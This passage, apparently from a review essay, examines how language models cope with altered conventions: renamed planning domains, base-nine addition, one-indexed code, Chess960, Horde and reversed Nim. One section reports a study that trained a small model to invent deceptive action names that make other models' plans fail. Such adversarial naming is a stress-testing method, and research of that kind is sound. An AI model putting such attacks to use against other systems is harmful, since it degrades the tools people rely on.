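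A long valid plan need not involve any search. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. (They credit the models in the earlier study with plans of up to 1,194 steps, but that figure is the length of LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan.) In their main tests, several target blocks sit in different towers and the goal is to stack them on one another. If *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, and there are *n* targets, the shortest plan takes

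2 × (sum of all *d*(*b*)) + 2(*n* − 1) steps.

Moving each covering block to the table takes two steps, and so does moving each target except the bottom one, which stays where it is.

When its plans worked, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, however long that plan was. Bohnet and colleagues read this as a sign that the model simulates the problem step by step. But a fixed procedure (dig out each target, then stack them) would also take a constant amount of text per step, and in these problems it gives the shortest plan. The researchers concede that they can't rule out that the model is repeatedly applying a pattern. In a variant with two targets in each tower, the fixed procedure takes more steps than necessary. Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of problems it solved in the fewest steps fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans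 were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. This looks more like applying a procedure to problems it doesn't suit than searching for a good plan.

Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems as operations on a graph. The table became a root node, each tower a branch, and `unstack` became `DETACH_NODE`. This is close to a renaming, but the new words have their own meanings and the prompt no longer uses PDDL. In the original form, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with over 100 targets. In the disguised form, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 targets and failed consistently beyond 150. When the researchers increased the height and number of towers along with the number of targets, it started making mistakes on smaller problems in the disguised form, but it also solved some problems larger than any it had solved in the original form.

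The paper reports that Gemini solved problems with far more targets than LAMA, which stopped solving them at about 25. LAMA had 60 seconds per problem in that experiment, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed, so the result is better evidence of performance under a short time limit than of what a classical planner can do.

### Did the models see through the random names?

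If Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the original domains behind the random names, that would easily explain why it solved only 14 fewer problems after the renaming. Corrêa and colleagues checked its reasoning traces and found that it had identified four of the eight domains.

If recognition keeps the model's score up, the score should fall less in the domains it recognised. Each group of four domains has 180 problems.

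| Domains | Original | Renamed | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini identified | 104 (57.8%) | 97 (53.9%) | 7 |
| Other four | 141 (78.3%) | 134 (74.4%) | 7 |

Renaming lowered the model's results by the same amount in the domains it recognised and in those it is not known to have recognised, so recognition did not visibly reduce the loss. In the second group, it still solved three quarters of the problems under names it could not have memorised. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can work from a planning problem's rules without first identifying the problem.

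The comparison is only suggestive. The domains were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The four that Gemini identified were harder for it even with their usual names, and it might have lost far more than seven problems in a harder domain if it had not recognised that domain. The traces are also incomplete. A model can use a resemblance without mentioning it, and Bohnet and colleagues point out that the traces Google provides are summaries of the full reasoning. The second group may therefore contain unreported recognition. The first may include problems on which the model noticed the resemblance too late to use it, or not at all, because it did not necessarily identify a domain in all 45 of that domain's problems.

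The numbers are also small. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains and losses by domain imply that at least 55 of the 360 problems switched between solved and unsolved when renamed. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were about as changeable, with 27 such problems in each group, and each switch was equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two groups' losses would then have a standard error of about √54, or seven problems. Recognition could have prevented a dozen losses in the first group, nearly twice the loss observed, and the two groups' losses might still have been equal.

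A model that recognises a domain may still have to work out a solution. Recognising Blocksworld gives it a general procedure for solving the problems, whereas recognising Sokoban tells it that boxes get stuck in corners but leaves it to find the moves. To measure what recognition contributes, an experimenter would have to vary it within a domain, for example by telling the model the domain's name in half of the runs.

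### Names that hurt more than others

Both the size of the drop and its meaning depend on which new names the experimenter chooses. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) compared several namings of the same tasks. One used random English words, another used deceptive names invented by a small language model, and a third used names from that same model after they had trained it by reinforcement learning to make another model's plans fail. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution.

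| Blocksworld, success rate in one attempt | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Random English words | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Deceptive names, untrained | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Deceptive names, trained to cause failure | 0.33 | 0.40 |

How much DeepSeek-R1 loses when the names change therefore depends on the new names. On a simpler task, in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, the model's score fell from 0.83 to 0.73 with random words and to 0.14 with the trained names. The trained names were designed to be a worst case, so the 0.14 doesn't estimate how the model would do on an ordinary unfamiliar task. It does show a weakness to renaming that a classical planner doesn't have.

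When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each name stood for, it recovered most of the meanings, including those in the namings on which its planning had failed. It then planned well using its own translation. It seems that the model could recover the meanings when asked but did not reliably do so while planning. GPT-4 had gained little from a full glossary, so models appear to have become better at using a translation since then.

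The effect of renaming on older models also depends on how hard the problems are. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the action and property names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 67.5% with the original names, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and finally 40.0% with all the names replaced. With only 40 problems, the 95% intervals are wide, at 52.0% to 79.9% for the first score and 26.3% to 55.4% for the last. But 40% is still far above the scores of comparable models on *PlanBench*'s renamed problems, which were all below 5%. This is probably because the 40 problems were easier. Debnath and colleagues drew them from a set of 126, half of which needed four steps or fewer, and in 15 of the 126 the goal already held at the start.

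In *GenePlan* (2026), a language model writes and gradually improves programs meant to solve every problem in a domain. Removing the names from the PDDL severely reduced its ability to produce working programs. Since the programs produce the plans, familiar names evidently help a model devise a general method as well as write out a particular plan.

However, lost meaning may not be the only reason scores fall on renamed problems. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a study of a language model trained on planning problems, notes that new names also change how the text breaks into tokens, which may account for part of the model's drop. It also notes that using new names for every problem removes both the meaning of the names and their consistency from one problem to the next.

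### Results that conflict

In the study by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored near-perfectly, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored much lower. GPT-5.4 solved 49.3% of the Logistics problems with the usual names and 7.3% with deceptive names. It solved 33.3% of the renamed Blocksworld problems. Taken at face value, the 42-point drop on Logistics would mean that a 2026 model was almost as dependent on familiar names as GPT-4.

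Something in how GPT-5.4 ran or answered probably lowered its scores, perhaps a setting that limited its reasoning. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, it averaged about 28% over four *PlanBench* tasks on which the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. In 2024, o1-preview had solved 94% of *PlanBench*'s ordinary Logistics problems. The marking is also uncertain because the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference solution instead of having a validator execute it, and a correct plan can differ from the reference. When they marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, its score varied by 6 points on renamed Blocksworld and 7 on renamed Logistics. That is too little to explain the drop but enough to make smaller differences between scores unreliable.

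In the same study, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into PDDL, correct the translation in several rounds, and pass it to a classical planner. With this method, it scored 100% on both renamed tasks. GPT-5.4 could therefore extract the rules from the unfamiliar wording accurately enough for a planner to use them, and its difficulty was in producing the plan itself.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tested the separate pieces of reasoning that planning requires, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, and Kokel and colleagues concluded that they lacked even the basic ability to identify the possible actions. This seems to conflict with valid plans of 500 steps, in which every action has to be possible when it is taken. The two results are compatible if the models can identify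 one useful next action without being able to list all the possible ones. A planner that searches needs the full list because it has to consider alternatives, but a model that follows a procedure does not.

Among the newer papers, Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested models from 2025, and Debnath and colleagues tested one from 2024. There appear to be no published scores on renamed planning tasks for any model released since mid-2026, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 out of 360 is the highest known result on the large problems.

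## Changing the number base and other fixed conventions

The planning tests described so far changed only the names. Wu and colleagues change one convention behind a task, tell the model what the new convention is, and compare its scores under the original and new conventions. Their simplest case is addition, where they change the number base.

### 27 + 62 by hand

In base ten, a column holds digits up to 9, and a total of ten or more carries over. Base nine has no digit 9, so a column carries as soon as its total reaches nine.

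| Step | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits, 7 and 2 | nine: write 9, carry nothing | nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits, 2 and 6, and any carry | eight: write 8, carry nothing | nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Write the last carry in front | nothing to write | 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

In base nine, 27 + 62 = 100. The number 27 means two nines plus seven, or twenty-five, and 62 means six nines plus two, or fifty-six. They add up to eighty-one, or nine nines, which is written as 100 in base nine.

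Both calculations follow the same steps, and the difficulty in base nine comes from remembered base-ten facts. Anyone who has learned "7 + 2 = 9" will want to write a 9, and a model may have seen the whole sum with the answer 89. That mistake would be visible because base nine has no digit 9, but often the mistake would not be. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base ten and 62 in base nine, and both answers look like ordinary base-nine numbers.

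A model can avoid base-nine addition by converting both numbers to base ten, adding them, and converting the result back. Wu's group treat a new base as forcing a model to work under the new rule, unlike changes it can undo by swapping words back. Conversion also undoes the change, although it takes more arithmetic. A correct answer therefore shows that the model used the definition of the base somewhere, but it may have done all its adding in base ten.

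### The arithmetic experiment

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested four models, none of them a reasoning model: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. Each model got 1,000 random two-digit addition problems in each of five bases, with no solved example. The prompt named the base and listed its digits, including the extra digit A for base eleven. For bases other than ten, they kept only problems whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero. They ran every test with and without the added phrase "Let's think step by step". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

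| Model | Step-by-step phrase | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| | yes | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| | yes | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | no | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| | yes | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| PaLM 2 | no | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
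| | yes | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Without the phrase, every model was nearly perfect in base ten, and three of the four failed most sums in every other base. GPT-4 did much better than the rest but got fewer than a quarter of the base-nine sums right. It could usually name the next number in base nine when asked, so it had understood the instruction at least superficially.

Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 are rarely used. Wu's group found that all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. The table mostly supports this. One exception is Claude 1.3 with the step-by-step phrase, which scored lower in base 8 than in base 11. A general addition procedure that took the base as a setting should work as well in base 9 as in base 8.

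The effect of the prompt to work step by step may also be a sign of memorised answers. In base 8, the prompt lowered GPT-4's score by 22 points and Claude's almost to zero. The researchers suggest that a model may have memorised some answers without knowing how to derive them, so it makes more mistakes when it has to write out the derivation. They also suggest that the prompt may make a simple task look hard and lead the model to overcomplicate it. Memorisation doesn't explain GPT-4's results in base 16 well, since that base is also common and the prompt raised its score by 11 points.

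### Longer sums and worked examples

Two follow-up experiments used GPT-4 with the step-by-step phrase. One used longer numbers. The other put worked examples in the prompt, each showing two numbers added column by column in the same base as the question.

| Base | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 2 digits, 1 example | 2 digits, 4 examples | 2 digits, 8 examples | 2 digits, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
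| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 25.7 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 88.7 |

As the numbers grew, accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorisation, because extra digits shouldn't much affect a model that has memorised the answer. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised most of those sums whole. It had more probably learned reliable facts about small parts of base-ten sums.

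Part of the decline also comes from errors accumulating across columns. If GPT-4 had the same independent chance of error in each column, its 38.6% accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 would imply about 62% accuracy per column. That predicts 24% on three-digit sums and 15% on four-digit sums, and the actual figures were 32.2% and 14.6%. Accuracy in base 16 fell much faster than this calculation predicts. By four digits it was lower than in base 9, while accuracy in base 8, the other common base, was still higher.

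One worked example raised GPT-4's base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%, so the model evidently already had most of the ability it needed for that base but did not show it with the plain prompt. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered the score. The researchers suggest this may be because those bases use letters as digits. With sixteen examples, the gap closed in base 8 but remained at 11 to 13 points in the other three unusual bases.

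Wu's group thought the improvement was levelling off and that more examples were unlikely to remove the gap. Their figures support this better for base 9 than for bases 11 and 16, where going from eight examples to sixteen still removed about a third of the remaining errors. It is also unclear what GPT-4 gained from the examples. Sixteen examples show 32 column sums, and base 9 has only 45 different pairs of digits, so the prompt supplied many of the sums GPT-4 needed as well as the procedure.

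### Counting list positions from one

Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so position 4 in the string "qrstu" is the letter u. Languages such as R and MATLAB count from one, which makes position 4 the letter t. Wu and colleagues told models about an invented language, ThonPy, that is identical to Python except that it counts from one, then asked them for the output of programs. On 113 test cases where the two conventions give different outputs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy with a prompt to think step by step, and GPT-3.5's fell from 54.0% to 10.6%.

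They also had the models write programs, using HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short coding problems. GPT-4's success rate fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. On the 53 problems whose reference solution stops working under the new convention, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Those figures imply that it also fell, from about 90% to 81%, on the other 111 problems, where the reference solution, written in ordinary Python, still passes.

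### How common the variant is

Other tasks in the suite also suggest that models do better under more common conventions, but the evidence is weaker than for arithmetic. When GPT-4 had to give finger positions for 120 guitar chords, it did best among the altered tunings with "drop-D", which guitarists often use. With the step-by-step phrase, however, it got only two more chords right in drop-D than in the next-best altered tuning (31 against 29).

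In another task, the models worked out the coordinates of objects in a room from compass directions. GPT-4 scored 98% in the default version, 71% when the researchers swapped north and south, and 24% or less under every other change. The default put north at the negative end of the vertical axis, as image-processing software does, so the swap produced the layout of an ordinary school graph. PaLM 2 scored 84% in the default version and 95% after the swap. Choosing a default involves a guess about the training data, which may have been wrong for PaLM 2.

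Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, allow a cleaner comparison because only the number changes. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), Prabhakar and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the popular shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places but less well on the others. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested models on common and rare versions of five tasks, including ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 places respectively. Five earlier models were much more accurate on the common versions. o1 was about equally accurate on both, but it used far more tokens on the rare versions of two tasks, including the cipher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy similarly held up on renamed planning problems, while its reasoning grew longer.

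Familiar notation may account for part of the advantage. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models do arithmetic better when the numerals are in common scripts and formats. Writing the digits in another script only renames them, so the answer to every problem stays the same.

### Reasoning and reciting on a continuum

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model and lie on a continuum. Their main evidence is that original and altered scores are correlated. On most tasks, the models that did best on the original version also did best on the altered one. GPT-4 was also less accurate on longer sums in every base, and it had more trouble with the same kinds of guitar chord in standard and altered tunings. The researchers take this as a sign that some ability carries over and that ordinary tests still have value.

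The correlation with difficulty is weak evidence for a shared procedure. A four-digit sum allows more errors whatever method the model uses, and Wu's group acknowledge that the correlations need not be causal. A correlation between models would be stronger evidence, but the arithmetic results can't show one because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 100% in base ten without the step-by-step phrase. In base eight they scored 8.3% and 82.3%. On the compass task, GPT-4 had the best default score with the phrase but also the largest losses, so the correlation reversed.

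The middling scores are better evidence for the continuum. GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy on base-nine addition can't come from remembered base-ten answers, because the researchers had removed every sum that has the same answer in both bases. It is also far too low for a model that reliably carries out a general procedure.

### Reasoning models and unusual bases

There appears to be no good measurement of how the leading models of 2026 handle unusual number bases. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on many kinds of number task, but none of those it lists uses an unusual base. Two-digit sums in such bases would probably be too easy for these models anyway. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) used ten puzzles built on the number systems of languages such as Yoruba and Drehu, with bases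 from 5 to 24. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all ten.

The most detailed recent results come from smaller models that anyone can download. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS families addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. The prompt for base-7 addition stated when to carry. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. On average, 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts.

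That contrast overstates the effect of the base, because the operation changes too. The models could write at most 10,240 tokens per attempt, and base-7 multiplications took 7,391 on average, so some attempts may have failed because they reached the limit. Addition alone is a fairer measure. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 8% of three-digit base-7 sums right on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. A model with an independent 8% chance on every attempt would reach about 93%, so this one seems able to do the sums, but very unreliably.

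Results on programming conventions are less encouraging. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether open models built for coding and reasoning could tell if a program broke the formal rules of its language, which were supplied with it. The models did especially badly when the rules required them to ignore the familiar meanings of symbols. This result is closer to the one for ThonPy than to the one for base-nine addition, and it suggests that strong associations can still override a written rule, at least in open models.

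### Following a procedure without choosing

None of these tasks requires planning. Someone adding in base nine works through the columns in a fixed order, and each column has one correct result, so they never have to compare two possible next steps by where they lead. In the notation for planning problems, both this and predicting a program's output are like computing *T* along a sequence of actions that someone else has already chosen.

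To solve the Blocksworld problem with room for only two blocks on the table, a model has to apply the new limit correctly at each step, much as it has to carry at nine in base-9 addition. Unlike in addition, it must also see that A can no longer go on the table and find that putting A on C leads to the goal.

Failure on a changed convention is limited evidence that a model would plan poorly under changed rules, because the model may only lack the number facts. Success is even weaker evidence that it can plan, since a pocket calculator with a setting for the base would get every sum right without making any choices.

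## Changing the rules of chess and other games

Unlike column addition, games involve choosing between options. A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, and how good each one is depends on what the opponent can do next. But some experiments that use games only test whether a model can tell if a move is legal, which doesn't require comparing moves.

### Which change goes with which measure

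An experimenter can change the starting position, the way the pieces move, the goal, or the constraints on play. Chess960 changes the starting position by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns. Both players get the same order, with their bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. This allows 960 arrangements, including the usual one. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, traces the idea to a Dutch chess enthusiast's proposal of 1792. Former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed the present version in 1996 to stop players from winning through memorised openings, which at the highest level can cover the first 15 to 20 moves. He wanted to separate memory from understanding in human players, much as altered tasks are meant to do in language models.

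A new movement rule changes what an action does. For example, knights might jump three squares and then one to the side, instead of two and one. A new constraint, such as a ban on castling, only removes moves. A new goal changes *G* in the notation for planning problems but not *T*, so the moves and their effects stay the same.

These changes produce different mistakes. A model that ignores a new movement rule will try illegal moves and overlook new legal ones. A model that ignores a ban will make an illegal move only when it chooses a banned move. A model that ignores a new goal can play a whole game legally, so counting illegal moves would not reveal the mistake.

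Researchers have asked models to judge whether given moves are legal, counted how often models produce legal moves of their own, and scored the quality of the moves they choose. Judging legality requires checking preconditions along a sequence that someone else has chosen, and a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. Producing a legal move is harder because the model isn't choosing between two answers, but this measure counts all legal moves equally, whatever their quality. Only move quality tests planning directly, since a good move leads to a better position than the alternatives. Even then, a player may have recognised the move instead of working it out.

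### A goal that reverses the best move

Nim is small enough to show exactly how changing the goal affects play. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap. Whoever takes the last object wins in the usual version and loses in the reversed one. With heaps of 3 and 1, the player to move has four options.

| Move | Heaps left | Taking the last object wins | Taking the last object loses |
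|---|---|---|---|
| Take one from the heap of 3 | 2 and 1 | loses | loses |
| Take two from the heap of 3 | 1 and 1 | **wins** | loses |
| Take the whole heap of 3 | 1 | loses | **wins** |
| Take the heap of 1 | 3 | loses | loses |

In the usual game, leaving heaps of 1 and 1 wins because the opponent has to take one object and leave the last. Under the reversed goal, that move loses because the player who makes it has to take the last object. The winning move is to take the whole heap of 3, which forces the opponent to take the last object.

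A program can solve both versions with one rule. A position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. The versions differ only in the value of the empty table, where the program starts its calculation. A player who faces an empty table has lost the usual game but won the reversed one. Changing that value reverses the choice between the second and third moves. A player who works out consequences can therefore play the reversed game without any new skill, while one who relies on the remembered rule "leave equal heaps" will lose.

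However, most Nim positions would make poor test items. Among the 49 pairs of heaps with one to seven objects each, the winning move changes in only 12, those in which one heap has a single object and the other has more. When both heaps have at least two objects and their sizes differ, leaving equal heaps wins under either goal. On a test that used random pairs, a model would mostly get credit for using the old strategy.

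### Scoring moves when the usual engine doesn't know the game

In ordinary chess, researchers score moves with an engine, a program that searches ahead and estimates how good a position is for each side. The standard choice is Stockfish. It evaluates the position before and after the move, from the point of view of the player who moved, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The centipawn loss is

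loss = min(max(0, before − after), 1,000).

The best move has a loss of zero, and a loss of a few hundred is a serious blunder. The cap keeps a few very large losses from dominating the average.

Stockfish can play Chess960 because the goal and the pieces' moves are the same as in standard chess. In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish looks for checkmate, so it can't play Black's side. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) instead used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports many variants.

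If no engine supports the variant, an experimenter can completely solve a game as small as Nim. For a larger game, one option is to write a search program for the new rules and have the model play full games against it, with the program set to several strengths. The results give a rating, which measures how well the model plays overall but doesn't identify which moves were mistakes. Scoring a new goal with an engine built for the old one would be worse than having no score, because the engine could mark a losing move as best, as it would in the Nim position above.

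### Swapped pieces and an altered SET rule

Wu and colleagues included two games in their set of altered tasks. In the chess task, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, which gives one of the 960 starting positions in Chess960. A model read an opening of four moves, two by each side, and said whether all of them were legal, but it did not play the game.

Each version had 400 openings, half legal only from the usual position and half only from the swapped one. In one opening, for example, both players advance a pawn and then bring out the bishop behind it, which is illegal from the swapped position because the bishops start elsewhere. A model that ignored the swap should therefore get every altered question wrong, while guessing would give 50%. However, the sample altered question printed by Wu's group doesn't fit this design. It includes a knight move from f1 to e2,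 which is impossible from either position, so a model that ignored the swap would still answer correctly.

GPT-4 was less accurate at following the pieces through a given sequence of moves when it started from the swapped position, and it was also less accurate on the group's other altered tasks. The chess result doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have found a good move from either position.

In the card game SET, each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number, each with three possible values. Three cards form a SET if, for every attribute, their values are all the same or all different. Wu's group changed the rule only for number, so that exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number. The models were given twelve cards containing only one valid SET, along with two of its cards, and had to pick the third.

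In the printed example, the two given cards are two open green ovals and one solid green diamond. Under the usual rule, the third card must show three striped green squiggles. Under the altered rule, it must show one or two of them. Any two cards determine the third in ordinary SET, but they leave two candidates in the altered game, and the model has to find which one is on the board. A model could therefore lose accuracy because of the extra search as well as habit.

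The researchers gave the models two cards because they could not reliably find a whole SET. In both versions, GPT-4 became less accurate as it had to find more of the cards. Like the chess task, SET involves no sequence of actions. It tests whether a model can apply an unfamiliar condition, which is a small but necessary part of planning under a new goal.

### Networks that only play chess

Mészáros and colleagues tested the quality of moves chosen by a specialised chess network, not a language model. The network has 270 million parameters and was trained to imitate Stockfish's choices on more than 500 million positions from online games. It reads a description of the board and outputs one move without searching, and its moves aren't restricted to legal ones. The researchers removed about 2.5 million positions from its training data, including those with more pieces of one type than a player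 starts with, to test it on kinds of position it had never seen.

This network takes only a board as input, so researchers cannot tell it about a new rule. The experiment therefore shows how far what the network learned in training carries over to unfamiliar positions. A language model, by contrast, can also read the new rule and use it.

The table gives percentages for some of the positions. The last two columns show how often the network's move was Stockfish's first choice or among its top three.

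| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 |
| Starting positions from Chess960 | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 |
| Real games with extra pieces, such as a third queen | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 |
| Invented boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last row shows that the share of legal moves is a poor measure of how well a model plays. On boards crowded with knights, nine out of ten moves were legal, but almost none were good.

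The scores for the starting positions are harder to interpret because several moves are usually about equally good at the start of a game, so a reasonable choice may not match Stockfish's. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. But a starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and Mészáros and colleagues say that neither the network nor Stockfish ever moved a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12. Picking one of the 12 at random would land in the top ten 83% of the time. The top-three score is more informative, since random choice would give only 25%.

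The researchers also had the network play complete games in three tournaments, each against five weakened versions of an engine. Every player played 500 games. The relative ratings in the next table are scaled so that the six players in a tournament average zero. The third column gives the network's lead over the level-2 engine, and the last column gives its rating on the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs.

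| Game | Relative rating | Lead over level 2 | Place out of six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 88 | 115 | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | −110 | −124 | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | −350 | −360 | 6th | 1178 |

By the usual rating formula, a lead of 115 points means scoring about 66% against that opponent, and a deficit of 124 means about 33%. The switch to Chess960 therefore roughly halved the network's score against the same engine. The network must have had trouble with the positions after the opening rather than with choosing opening moves, because Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides in those games.

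The network's Lichess ratings in ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so they get worse at Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. But Lichess rates players separately in each variant, and the researchers could not choose the opponents, so similar ratings don't establish similar strength. The engine games are better evidence that the network lost some of its skill.

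### What the Horde games show about a new goal

Horde is the only game in these experiments with a new goal. Black has ordinary pieces but must capture White's 36 pawns instead of giving checkmate, while White has the usual goal but only pawns. Mészáros and colleagues report that the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and conclude that it copes better with a new goal than with an unfamiliar set of pieces.

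The paper's table of results, which lists each player's wins as White against each opponent, doesn't support this. No games were drawn, and the network's opponents won 205 of the 250 games in which it played Black, so it won 45. The figure of 76 is its total for both colours. Black is also the easier side to play, and won 613 of the 1,000 games that the engines played among themselves. The network won about 1.5 times as many games with Black as with White, and the engines about 1.6 times as many, so the advantage of playing Black can explain the whole difference.

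Capturing undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so a player with that habit can also make progress towards Black's goal in Horde without knowing what it is. In the Nim example, a player who follows the old habit loses at once. A test of whether a player has understood a new goal needs positions like that, where the usual best move is a mistake.

### Good moves without general ability

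Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, gives a reason to doubt that a model must be planning if it finds strong moves in difficult positions. He trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. He then compared it with ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters that its developers had further trained on chess games, puzzles and websites.

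The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. None of these positions appeared in the training puzzles. The best version of KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of the positions, compared with 27.9% for the stronger version of ChessGPT. KinGPT can't explain a move or read a rule, but its score shows that a small network can learn to recognise winning moves in new positions without writing out calculations.

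Tang attributes the success of such models largely to pattern-matching. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out some look-ahead inside the network, and it changes none of the rules of chess. His other comparisons show how narrow the skill can be. A second version of KinGPT was trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weakened copies of itself. On the same puzzles, it produced a correct move 2.2% of the time and a legal one 28.3% of the time. Tang emphasises the type of position in its training data, but the amount of data may explain much of the difference, since this version was trained on about 55,000 positions and the puzzle-trained version on 13 million.

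The wording of the prompt also mattered. ChessGPT's developers reported that telling the model how many moves remained until checkmate raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. In Tang's test, the same kind of hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%. For RedPajama, the general language model from which ChessGPT was made, the hint reduced the share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%. Since a change in wording can have a large effect by itself, a drop in performance may not be due to a new rule if the prompt has also changed.

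Tang also let RedPajama try up to ten times while a checking program rejected illegal or weak moves and explained why. The model then produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions but a correct one in only 21.2%, so the gap between legality and quality remained.

### General language models in unfamiliar positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested general language models on 500 familiar, 500 less familiar and 500 random chess positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. To create the less familiar positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. For the random positions, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the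 board.

The rules were the same in all three groups, and every model had to name one move. The next table gives the percentage of illegal moves and the average centipawn loss, with an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. Each cell lists the results for familiar, less familiar and random positions, in that order. GPT-5 was scored with a different move notation and a shallower Stockfish search, so small differences between its figures and the other rows mean little.

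| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal moves (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0 / 21.0 / 65.0 | 56 / 441 / 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0 / 0 / 12.4 | 9 / 70 / 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2 / 8.2 / 51.6 | 14 / 207 / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2 / 17.0 / 72.0 | 35 / 434 / 830 |

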